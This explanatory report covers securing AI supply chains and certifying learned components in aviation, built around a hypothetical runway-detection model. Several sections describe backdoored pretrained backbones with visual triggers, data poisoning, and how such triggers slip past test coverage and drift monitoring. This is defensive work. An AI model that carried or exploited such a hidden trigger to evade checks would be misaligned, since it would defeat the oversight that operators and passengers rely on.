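Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much this protection slows training. Each GPU worked on different examples, and the GPUs exchanged results at every step in messages that the secure hardware encrypted and authenticated. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without the protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. When the GPUs sent fewer, larger messages, the GPT-2-XL step still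 took 3.03 times as long.

The number of exchanges grows with the number of GPUs, and the largest models train on many thousands. Those systems divide up the work differently, so results from four GPUs can't reliably predict their overhead, but the results don't suggest that it would disappear. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* calls training entirely inside secure hardware often impractical, although it is referring to the older kind that protects only the main processor. Cesarano and Monperrus say that neither hardware attestation nor statistical comparison exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

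### Splitting the runway detector's pipeline

The hypothetical runway detector is far smaller than those models, so its makers have better options. The company could check each step like this:

| Step | Can another machine repeat it exactly? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling photographs | No | Suppliers and labellers sign what they deliver |
| Filtering the photographs | Yes, with a fixed file order and fixed random numbers | Run the scripts again and compare hashes |
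| Training the backbone | Not by the company | Verify the laboratory's signature and training record |
| Fine-tuning | Perhaps, on identical hardware and software | Repeat the run, or train in secure hardware |
| Quantising | Yes, if the company records the settings and sample images | Run the exporter again and compare hashes |
| Compiling the flight code | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Build again and compare hashes |

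The second machine should have different administrators, so that one intruder is less likely to control both. It also needs its own copy of each tool. If both machines ran the same tampered exporter, they would produce the same bad file and the hashes would match. The company could reduce this risk by building the second exporter from source code that its engineers had reviewed.

Fine-tuning may fit on a single GPU, which would avoid the constant exchange of data between GPUs that slowed Lee and colleagues' experiments. Training inside secure hardware would then probably be practical for the company. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) also recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage of training. If training stops overnight and restarts from a saved file, this check detects any change made to the file in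 the meantime.

Matching hashes for the flight code would show that nobody tampered with the compilation, but not that the code gives the same answers as the trained model. The backbone remains the weakest point because the company has only the laboratory's signed record of how it was trained.

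## Security checks in the development pipeline

A security check protects a product only if the team runs it before each release and acts on the result. A DevSecOps pipeline does both automatically at its gates. Teams automate these checks because manual security reviews take a lot of effort and can slow down releases (Fu, Pasuksmit and Tantithamthavorn, 2024, *AI for DevSecOps*).

### The gates, stage by stage

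For the hypothetical runway detector, the gates might look like this:

| Stage | What enters | Check | Evidence it leaves | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Packages, tools, pretrained backbone | Verify hashes and signatures, scan the files, search the backbone for a trigger | Scan reports, AI-BOM entries | Quarantine the component and keep the approved version |
| Data | Photographs and labels | Verify suppliers' signatures, look for outliers, inspect a random sample | Signed list of hashes, inspection record | Reject the delivery |
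| Training | Dataset, backbone, training program, settings | Verify the hash of every input and of each saved checkpoint | Signed training record | Stop, and restart from the last verified checkpoint |
| Evaluation | New checkpoint, separate test images | Measure accuracy by weather and light, and on images with suspicious marks | Signed report that names the checkpoint's hash | Keep the previous model and investigate |
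| Packaging | Checkpoint, exporter, compiler, handwritten code | Repeat the build on a second machine, run test images through the result | Two build records, complete AI-BOM | Discard the package and examine the tools |
| Release | Package and all its evidence | Confirm that the evidence refers to this package, get two people's approval | Signed approval | Block the release |
| Operation | Live images, reports of new flaws | Verify the installed software, compare its output with another instrument, search the AI-BOM | Logs, alerts | Switch to the other instrument, then roll back or repair |

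The company can enforce the first gate by letting engineers download components only from an internal registry. Components that have passed still need periodic checks. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a NIST publication (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), recommends frequent scans and tests for flaws that earlier checks missed.

Data needs its own gate because a dataset can change when no code does. A supplier might start cropping its photographs differently without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a small change to the software that collects the data, such as how it retries failed downloads, can alter the mix of examples. The gate should measure the dataset's composition as well as hash it. If the share of night photographs falls from 12 per cent in one version to 3 per cent in the next, someone should find out why.

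The Coalition for Secure AI warns against letting developers start a production training run with unreviewed code from their own computers. It recommends that two people review any change to the model's code.

The coalition also lists faked evaluation results as a threat, since an insider needs only a false passing report to release a bad model. It recommends tamper-proof records of the test procedure and the results. The pass mark needs the same protection because it is a setting in a file that somebody could edit.

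The release gate should cover settings too. In an online service, a routing rule can send users to a different version of a model without anybody changing a model file.

Software can also change after release. *Security Challenges of Complex Space Applications* (Paulik, 2024) describes how a skilled attacker could alter a program while its server restarts, and ordinary health monitoring would show little sign of it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model's signature after training, before deployment and while the system runs. It also suggests recording which functions the model's software normally calls, so that an alarm can go off if the running software opens a network connection it never opened in testing.

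### Fast checks and slow checks

Suppose the hypothetical company's developers submit 40 changes a day. Verifying hashes and signatures, looking up dependencies, scanning file formats and searching for passwords in the code might together take two minutes per change. That is 80 minutes of machine time a day, so these checks can run on every change.

Fine-tuning the model and evaluating it fully might take ten hours. Doing this for each of the day's 40 changes would keep about 17 machines busy around the clock, and developers would wait until the next day for a result. The company could instead do it once a night for all the changes together. If the resulting model failed because of a single change, engineers could test half of the changes, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on. They would find the cause in at most six more runs, or two and a half days.

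Some slow checks don't need to run often. The result of a trigger search on the backbone applies to every product that uses a file with the same hash, so the company needs to repeat the search only when a better method appears. Human inspectors need to look only at new photographs. Booth and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its makers retrain it or add a new source of data.

Setting a pass mark for a retrained model is hard. Suppose the current detector misses 10 of 10,000 test images on average. An equally good model would miss more than 10 about 42 per cent of the time by chance, so a limit of 10 would block many harmless updates. A limit of 20 would reject an equally good model about once in 600 times, but it would pass more than half of the models that miss twice as many images on average.

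More test images would help. With 100,000 images, the two kinds of model would miss about 100 and 200 on average, so a limit of 150 misses would nearly always tell them apart.

### Couplings that no package manager tracks

In ordinary software, a package manager prevents many mismatches between components because each package lists the versions it needs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe several couplings in AI systems that nobody lists.

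An adapter, for example, is a small file of extra weights that fits a large model to one task. Its makers leave the base model's weights w unchanged and train only an adjustment Δ, so that w + Δ does the task well. If the base model's publisher later releases new weights w′, a program can still compute

w′ + Δ

The files have matching sizes, so no error appears, but nobody has trained or tested this combination.

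Search indexes have a similar problem. Some AI assistants look up relevant passages before they answer. An embedding model E turns each passage d into a list of numbers E(d), which the index stores. The assistant retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to E(q), where q is the user's question. If an engineer installs a new embedding model E′ without rebuilding the index, the assistant compares E′(q) with E(d). Closeness between numbers from different models may mean nothing, but the assistant still retrieves the closest passages, even if they are irrelevant.

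Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for whole AI systems. An ordinary lockfile is a list, usually written by the package manager, of the exact version of every package in a program. The AI version would also list models, datasets, indexes and prompts, and state which of them depend on each other. Suppose the runway company also has a hypothetical assistant that answers engineers' questions from maintenance manuals. Part of its lockfile might look like this:

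```yaml
artifacts:
  language-model:  { version: "3.0", sha256: "91fe..." }
  adapter:         { version: "1.4", sha256: "c07b..." }
  embedding-model: { version: "2.2", sha256: "5ad8..." }
  search-index:    { version: "37",  sha256: "e613..." }
couplings:
  - { part: adapter, made_for: language-model, sha256: "91fe..." }
  - { part: search-index, made_for: embedding-model, sha256: "5ad8..." }
```

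Before the assistant starts, a program would hash each file and check both couplings. If somebody installed embedding model 2.3 and updated its entry but forgot to update the index, the hashes would no longer match and the program would not start the assistant. Old lockfiles would also help with rollback, because each describes a complete set of parts that worked together.

The program can enforce only the couplings that somebody has written down. It also can't tell whether an update is harmless. In ordinary software, a version number can signal that an update will break programs that rely on the old behaviour. Models have no equivalent, so the company has to test each new combination.

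### When the provider changes a hosted model

Many companies use a language model that runs on its provider's computers. They never receive the weights, so they have no file to hash. A lockfile can record the model's name, but the provider can change the weights without changing the name.

Cesarano and Monperrus cite research in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell over three months from 84 to 51 per cent, about what random guessing would score. A customer whose product relied on the earlier behaviour could have restored its own old prompts and filters, but the product would still have used the new model.

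To enforce a lockfile, a customer needs either their own copy of each artifact or a neutral registry that can't rewrite its history. Providers of hosted models usually offer neither. Some do offer dated versions, so Cesarano and Monperrus overgeneralize when they say that customers have no way to choose a version. But a dated version helps only until the provider withdraws it.

A proposed contract would require the provider to commit to a particular model version and sign a record of it. The customer would still have to trust the provider to run that version, but could get some independent evidence by sending the same test questions every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. The hypothetical runway detector doesn't require this trust because its model runs on the aircraft.

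### Failures without an error message

Suppose engineers rebuild the hypothetical assistant's search index, tighten its output filter and edit its standing instructions over two weeks, and its answers get worse. The monitoring screens show normal speed and no errors, so the company finds out only when enough people complain. By then, it doesn't know which change caused the decline. Cesarano and Monperrus use a similar example to argue for two additions to ordinary monitoring.

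The system should tag every answer with the versions of the parts that produced it. The hash of the lockfile could serve as the tag if the lockfile covers the prompts, filters and settings as well as the models. If the index changed on the 3rd, the filter on the 8th and the instructions on the 12th, and the bad answers began on the 9th, the filter is the most likely cause. If all three changed on the same day, engineers couldn't tell from the tags which change was responsible and would have to test combinations of the old and new parts, of which there are 2³ = 8.

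Second, a program should watch for statistical shifts in the answers, such as their length or how often the assistant refuses to answer. Suppose it normally refuses 2 per cent of questions. In a batch of 1,000 questions, the share will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off above about 3.3 per cent. Chance rarely produces a shift this large in one measurement, but a company that checked 20 such measures every hour would make 480 comparisons and get about one false alarm a day.

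A real shift may also have an innocent cause. The hypothetical runway detector's outputs would change in the first week of snow even if every part worked. Engineers can check by running a fixed set of stored images through the installed software. If the outputs for those images haven't changed, the likely cause is the weather or something else in the new images. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) recommends this kind of periodic test against expected or past results, especially for models that keep learning while in use.

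If drift reflects a real change in the world, the company may need to retrain the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting thresholds for drift and retraining on a schedule, but warns that attackers can feed a system inputs designed to shift its behaviour gradually. The company should therefore apply the same checks to data collected during operation as it does to data from a supplier.

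Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that mainstream software for running models offered neither capability. Even a company with both would probably miss a backdoor, because a trigger that appears once a year hardly affects an average.

### Following up a tampered dataset

Suppose a photograph supplier tells the hypothetical company that an intruder changed some runway positions in the supplier's March delivery. The company looks up the delivery's hash in its lineage graph to find the datasets and models that used it, a search nobody could automate for LAION-5B. It finds two versions of the filtered dataset that include the photographs, and detector versions 2.1 and 2.2, which it trained on those datasets. Version 2.0 is older than the delivery, so this change did not affect it. The company's release records then show which aircraft have the affected versions.

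The search also has to cover indirect routes. If the company used version 2.1 to suggest labels for new photographs, wrong positions may have spread to datasets that contain nothing from the March delivery.

The company then has to decide whether to keep using the detector. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. They also suggest being ready to switch from the model to other means at any time, which here would be the aircraft's other landing instruments.

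Rolling back to version 2.0 is quicker than retraining, and its lockfile lists everything the company needs. But version 2.0 may contain an image library with a flaw reported since then. The company could combine the old checkpoint with the corrected library, but it would then have to test the new combination.

Rolling back to an earlier version also requires having kept its files. Booth and colleagues give high priority to planning such responses but low priority to archiving each release, which seems inconsistent.

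To repair the detector permanently, the company removes the March photographs and any labels the affected detectors produced, then fine-tunes again. It should start from the backbone, not from version 2.2, because further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The new detector then goes through every later gate, and would probably need new approval before it could fly.

Retraining this detector might take one night, but retraining a large language model with poisoned text in its original training data could mean repeating the most expensive part of the project. Booth and colleagues advise companies to consider the time and cost of rebuilding a model when they plan their responses.

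The company should keep a sealed copy of the tampered photographs because investigators may need it to work out what the intruder wanted. If the detector's logs include version tags, investigators can also list every landing that used version 2.1 or 2.2 and compare the detector's output with the other instruments' output.

### What the guidance asks for

Three documents give broad advice on these checks. The Australian guidance, from October 2025, is for organisations that develop or deploy AI. Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is for executives, security staff and engineers. NIST's profile adds AI-specific tasks to its general framework for secure software development. The profile covers generative AI and very large general-purpose models, so a small image model like the hypothetical detector is outside its scope, though most of the advice would still apply.

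| Subject | Australian Signals Directorate | Coalition for Secure AI | Booth and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Validate on retrieval; prefer trusted sources and safe file formats | Don't deploy a model without a proper record of its origin | Verify origin and integrity; scan and test before use |
| Training data | Review and filter it; compare models trained on different datasets | Record sources, changes and the share of each source | Look for poisoning, bias and tampering before use |
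| Retesting | Periodically test live models against past results | Monitor continuously, with thresholds for drift | Test after retraining or adding a data source |
| Deployment and operation | Included | Included | Outside its scope |
| Response to a problem | Investigate, correct or remove suspect parts | Prepare incident plans for tampered models | Set criteria for stopping and rolling back |

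None of the three is binding on private companies. Booth and colleagues describe theirs as a starting point rather than a checklist, and expect organisations to leave out whatever doesn't suit their risks.

The Coalition for Secure AI and Booth and colleagues disagree most about components of unknown origin. The Coalition would block any model without proper provenance records. A company that applied this rule strictly would have to reject a large share of public models, because few come with signatures or complete documentation. Booth and colleagues accept that the origin of some data is unknown, and ask companies to record when it is. This is easier to follow but leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept.

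Booth and colleagues also recommend scanning all models for backdoors, which current tools cannot do reliably. The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious and says it can be hard to verify how well many AI security tools work.

The Australian suggestion to compare several models could help the hypothetical company. The company could train one detector without supplier A's photographs, another without supplier B's, and so on. If supplier B had planted a backdoor, the detector trained without B's photographs would disagree with the others, but only on images that contained the trigger.

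These documents cover couplings much less than hashes and access rights. But the Coalition for Secure AI warns that conflicts between embeddings from different models can make searches fail, and it recommends producing embeddings in a standard way.

### What organisations do in practice

There is little evidence on how many organisations run checks like these. *Securing the AI Supply Chain: Risks, Realities and Resilience* (Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, March 2026) reports a survey of people who were about to attend a workshop on the subject. Of these, 78 per cent said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28 per cent said theirs had changed vendors over problems with trust or compliance.

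Those percentages come from 18 people at 13 organisations, so they represent about 14 and 5 people. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true figure for limited visibility could be between about 52 and 94 per cent. The sample wasn't random, and people who attend such a workshop are probably more aware of the problem than most. Limited visibility still matters because it prevents an organisation from putting gates on its whole supply chain.

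The Plexal and Oxford report also describes teams that start small AI projects without any controls and employees who bypass security rules to save time. Models kept outside the development pipeline don't go through its security checks.

The Australian Signals Directorate cites research from 2025 in which around 25 per cent of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. This figure is hard to interpret because most organisations have no reliable way to detect poisoning. Some victims wouldn't know, and other organisations may have mistaken ordinary bad data for an attack.

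Paulik's 2024 study is older and doesn't focus on AI, but it covers an industry with requirements similar to aviation's. It describes how software reaches satellites built by Thales Alenia Space, a large supplier to the European Space Agency. Several levels of outside companies deliver components, some without source code. Thales Alenia Space assembles and tests them, then delivers the result to ground control centres and to the satellites. European suppliers had no shared system of digital certificates for signing what they delivered.

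Paulik interviewed five experts from space and aviation organisations and asked them to rank the worst security problems. Verifying software artifacts came first. Paulik illustrates it with an attack that passes every check:

1. An attacker who has access to a developer's computer alters a package that the developer has downloaded.
2. The developer submits some new code. The submission doesn't include downloaded packages, so the reviewer never sees the altered file.
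3. The developer checks that the packages have valid registry signatures, and they do.
4. The developer builds the program, which now contains the malicious code.
5. The developer hashes the finished program and sends the hash to the customer.
6. The customer computes the same hash and accepts the program.

No check compared the altered file with the original just before the build. The final hash was correct, but it was the hash of an infected program. A second build from fresh downloads would probably have exposed the change if the build was reproducible.

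All three experts who named this problem said that their organisations lacked the right tools for it. One added that a company can't hold a supplier to account for a bad component without tracing where it came from. Paulik acknowledges that five interviews can't show how common the problem is. Practice may also have improved since 2024.

### The pipeline as a target

The credentials a pipeline needs make it attractive to attackers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a single system may build container images, publish packages, export models and install them on live servers. An intruder who takes over that system can reach all of these and produce malicious files with valid signatures, as happened to LiteLLM in October.

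Adding more checks can make this worse because each one is another program that attackers can tamper with, as they did with the scanner in the March attack. Researchers at Plexal and Oxford call such tooling a "hidden exposure point" because much of it updates automatically and different teams or vendors may maintain different parts.

Giving each pipeline step only the access it needs, and only while it needs it, is better than removing the pipeline. Without a pipeline, developers would have to keep the credentials on their own computers, where they are harder to monitor. Booth and colleagues recommend limiting access this way for training pipelines and model registries, along with constantly searching for passwords and keys stored as plain text. Such a search helps only if somebody then revokes the keys it finds, which LiteLLM's team failed to do. Booth and colleagues also suggest that companies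 consider preventing all human access to model weights, so that a stolen employee account can't be used to alter them.

These checks don't stop somebody who controls the whole pipeline, so the final check should happen on a system the pipeline can't access. In the hypothetical company, a separate team could repeat the export and compilation on its own machine and sign the package only if the hashes match. The aircraft's software loader would require both that team's signature and the pipeline's. In October, an independent team building LiteLLM from its official source code would have got a different file and refused to sign.

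## What aviation authorities require of a learned component

A package that has passed every gate still needs an aviation authority's approval before it can be used in flight. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US. The company must show that its own mistakes are unlikely to endanger the aircraft, which is the safety track, and that deliberate attacks are unlikely to do so, which is the security track.

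### From a failure to an assurance level

On the safety track, engineers first list the ways each aircraft function could fail and judge the worst effect of each failure. The worst of these effects sets the software's design assurance level, which determines how much evidence the company needs under DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), an industry standard that both the FAA and EASA accept.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
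|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| Major: much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly smaller margins | D | 26 | No set amount |
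| None | E | 0 | None |

The level required of the hypothetical runway detector depends on how pilots use it. If it were their only guide in fog, a wrong position could cause a crash, and the detector would need level A. Suppose the company instead limits it to runways that also have radio landing guidance, and adds a short conventional program that compares the two positions and blanks the detector's display if they disagree. An authority might then accept that the worst effect of a detector failure is major, which means level C.

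The company has a strong reason to aim for level C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. It also won't let a company claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. The three know the process from the applicant's side through their work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

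### Where tracing breaks down

From level C upwards, engineers must be able to trace each piece of source code to a written requirement. For example, if the display must go blank when the camera sends no image for half a second, an engineer can point to the few lines that do this. If a reviewer finds lines that don't trace to any requirement, somebody has to justify or remove them, which gives some protection against planted code.

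The hypothetical company can trace requirements to the handwritten code that multiplies and adds the weights. But a requirement to find the runway's centreline within five metres traces to all the weights at once. No weight has a requirement of its own, so a reviewer can't pick out the ones that serve no legitimate purpose.

Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. In ordinary code, an unusual input may run lines that no test has run. A neural network usually performs the same calculations on every image, so Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. In a backdoored backbone, neurons that respond only to a white cross would count as covered, because the program computes their output even when it is zero.

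### Learning assurance

EASA replaces line-by-line tracing with learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and works on new inputs and slightly altered ones. It applies to models that are trained on the ground with labelled examples and don't change in flight.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side descends from requirements to code, and the right side climbs back through tests of larger and larger parts. A learned component needs two Vs, one for designing and training the model and another for turning it into flight software, which together make a W. For the hypothetical runway detector, the work would go as follows:

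1. **Requirements.** The company states what the detector must do and in what conditions, such as the runway widths, weather and light.
2. **Data.** It sets standards for completeness and correct labelling, checks the photographs against them, and separates the training images from the test images.
3. **Training.** It records how it made each version, so that an auditor can trace a model back to the raw photographs.
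4. **Verification of the model.** It measures accuracy on independent images, estimates how well the result carries over to new ones, and tests the effect of noise.
5. **Implementation.** It turns the frozen model into software under DO-178C and shows that the conversion hasn't degraded it.
6. **Verification of the system.** It tests the software on the aircraft's processor and then as part of the whole system.

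The first two steps could expose some attacks by accident. Many countries mark a closed runway with a white cross, so a careful list of conditions would include these crosses. The company would then notice that its photographs contain none and collect some that do. If the backbone's trigger resembled the cross, the new photographs might activate it.

In the fourth step, EASA expects a numerical limit on the error rate for new images. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 10,000 independent test images. The company can then say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 17 in 10,000, but only for images with the same mix of conditions. If 200 of the test images show snow and the detector misses none of them, the limit for snow is

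1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

which is nearly nine times as high. For a trigger that appears in no test image, the calculation gives no limit at all.

EASA sets these goals but does not prescribe how to reach them. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's new concepts.

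### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, in which a small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function, where a bad recommendation would do little harm. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would be enough. The network still had to meet all the usual requirements for level D.

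The FAA worries that the planned international standard for learned components focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, then show that the deployed system meets them. This has the advantage of testing the system that flies, but the development record may be more useful than tests for detecting a backdoor.

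### Does the flight code match the trained model?

Good test results for a trained model are weak evidence of how it will perform on the aircraft if converting it to flight code changes its outputs. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to check the conversion without repeating every test.

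Let f be the right answer, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the flight code's answer. For any input,

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

Suppose the hypothetical detector must never be wrong by more than 5 metres on the test images, and the trained model's largest error is 4.2 metres. If the flight code's answers always stay within 0.8 metres of the trained model's, the flight code can't be wrong by more than 5 metres on those images. Valot and colleagues derive similar margins for other measures, including average error and the overlap between a detected object and the real one.

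This splits the work between two teams. One tests the trained model against known answers and leaves some margin for the conversion. The other only compares the two versions' outputs, which doesn't require known answers, so the runway company could use large amounts of unlabelled footage.

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. The largest differences they measured from the trained model were:

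| Version of the network | Weight (allowed: 0.008) | Loads (allowed: 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit whole numbers, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit whole numbers, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit whole numbers, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |

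The 14-bit failure is odd, because 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. The published figures have only one significant digit, so the true value may have been higher and then truncated. Neither network processes images. The lowest precision tested was 10 bits, and both networks failed at that level. Many quantised image models use 8 bits, so the runway company couldn't assume that its model would pass.

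The conversion also required the researchers to rebuild the weight network by hand in a design tool, because the open-source code generators in the study couldn't handle its type of layer.

The results are measurements on a few thousand test inputs. Valot and colleagues leave a proof for every possible input to future work. Such a proof would rule out any large difference between the full-precision and quantised versions of a model, which would make it valuable against the attack in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. It wouldn't help against a backdoor already in the trained model.

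### The unfinished standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing the international standard, with regulators taking part. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. According to the committee's August slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only level C and below, and only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use.

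The publication date has slipped several times. An older copy of EUROCAE's page gave a target of 31 December 2025, and the August slides gave June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026. The delay isn't surprising, since the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The supporting material and worked examples are due in June 2027. Authorities would also have to accept the finished standard before companies could rely on it as they do on DO-178C.

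EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper mentions only the first proposal, which suggests that EASA hadn't yet published the second.

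For now, applicants work from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance rather than law. Issue 02, from March 2024, includes a case study of a real visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean. A proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision (EASA, 2026).

An authority can also write special conditions for a project that existing rules don't fit. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* takes this route because the specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover such systems. (The CAA is Britain's Civil Aviation Authority.)

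### Pretrained models, outside data and tools

The draft standard covers how a company collects, prepares and checks its data, and the published descriptions of it mention no exception for data from outside suppliers. The hypothetical company would therefore have to check purchased photographs against the same quality requirements as its own. It is less clear how the standard treats pretrained models, because neither the committee's slides nor the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues mentions them.

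EASA's Issue 02 has objectives for reusing a trained model, including assessing whether the model suits the new use. It also calls for documentation of the whole path from raw data to the deployed model. On a strict reading, that would include the dataset used to pretrain the backbone, which the runway company has never seen.

NPA 2025-07 responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't impose those requirements directly on certified aircraft equipment, but the EU has to take them into account in its aviation rules. They are unusually specific about the supply chain:

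- **Pretrained models.** Technical documentation must cover any pretrained systems and how the developer used or changed them. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against tampering with pretrained components.
- **Datasets.** Developers must address where the data came from and how somebody collected and labelled it, and guard against poisoning where appropriate.
- **Tools.** The documentation must also cover tools from third parties.

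It is uncertain how much of this detail EASA's final specifications will keep. The timetable has also changed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or, for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The extra time probably helps EASA, which had worried that ED-324 might not be ready in time to support its rules.

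Aviation already has a general rule that a company must qualify a development tool, meaning show that it is reliable enough for the job, if the company relies on the tool's output without checking it. EASA's September paper applies the same idea to AI tools, which may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. For training, EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the frozen model.

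This rule works for an exporter, whose input and output the company can compare. It works poorly for a training program because nobody can fully verify a checkpoint, so the company would do better to protect and record the training environment even if an authority doesn't require the company to qualify it.

### The security track

Blecken, Hintze and God point out in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* that DO-178C doesn't address security. For years, authorities dealt with cyberattacks through special conditions for individual aircraft types, such as the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787. In 2020, EASA made security part of its ordinary specifications for large aeroplanes with CS 25.1319, which requires manufacturers and suppliers to identify, assess and reduce security risks.

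Two industry documents explain how to comply. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) describes the process, which runs alongside the safety assessment, and DO-356A (ED-203A) supplies the methods. Analysts first identify threat conditions, which are the things that could go wrong for the aircraft if an attack succeeded. They then write threat scenarios, which describe step by step how an attacker could cause those conditions.

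Analysts judge the severity of a threat on the same scale as an accidental failure. They can't estimate its likelihood in the same way because an attacker, unlike a failing component, can wait for the best moment, so they assess how difficult the attack would be instead. The result sets a security assurance level for the protections, with level 3 for the most severe threats. Higher levels require more evidence that the protections work and have no exploitable flaws.

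These documents cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which is usually defined to include malware and forged data but not physical attacks. A tampered backbone seems to fit this definition. A cross painted beside a runway is harder to classify because it involves no electronic access, but it would have no effect without the tampered weights, so it makes sense to analyse the two together.

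### What Part-IS asks of organisations

CS 25.1319 covers the aircraft, while a set of EU rules called Part-IS covers the organisations that design, build and operate it. According to EASA, the first regulation in the set has applied to design and production organisations and airports since 16 October 2025. The second, which includes airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations, has applied since 22 February 2026.

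Each organisation must have an information security management system. EASA's guidance on the first regulation, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), covers this system. The organisation must assess and reduce risks to its own systems that could affect aviation safety, detect and respond to incidents, and report serious ones. The assessment includes risks that come through other organisations it works with.

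If the hypothetical runway company holds a design approval, Part-IS covers its photograph store, training cluster and build pipeline. An unrevoked key like the one that let attackers into LiteLLM would be a failure of the information security management system that Part-IS requires, even if nobody used the key. The laboratory that made the backbone probably has no aviation approval, so Part-IS wouldn't apply to it. The company would have to get any assurances it needs from the laboratory by contract, which is difficult when the backbone is a free download.

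### The industry's list of gaps

In February 2024, the US aerospace industry's trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, published *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*, an analysis of how these rules apply to machine learning. The analysis concludes that the existing standards may help to secure the program on the aircraft but don't fully protect against attacks on the training data or the training environment, and that current guidance offers no protection against data poisoning. It also lists attacks in which somebody copies a deployed model to study it, or arranges conditions so that the system never uses the model.

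The association complained that the committee writing the new standard was considering only accidental errors, and urged it to include security in the first edition. Otherwise, it warned, companies might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and authorities couldn't approve those systems. This warning may be too pessimistic, because an authority can agree on evidence for an individual project, as the FAA did with Collins on safety. But each company would then have to negotiate its own terms, with no guarantee that another authority would accept them.

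The committee didn't take the advice for the first edition. Its August 2025 slides list information security as out of scope, though in July it had approved a new subgroup on the subject, which planned to start by analyzing the gaps. EUROCAE now lists a report on information security concerns for AI in aviation, which is also still a draft due on 31 December 2026. Its title suggests it will describe problems rather than set out an accepted way to solve them.

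EASA's concept paper goes a little further than the industry standards. Issue 02, which came out a month after the association's analysis, has a section on information security for machine learning, with objectives that vary by risk.

### Military aircraft

National military authorities approve military aircraft, which are outside EASA's civil rules. These authorities often borrow civil standards, so delays in developing those standards can affect military aircraft too. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found that military work on rules for machine learning lagged behind the civil effort.

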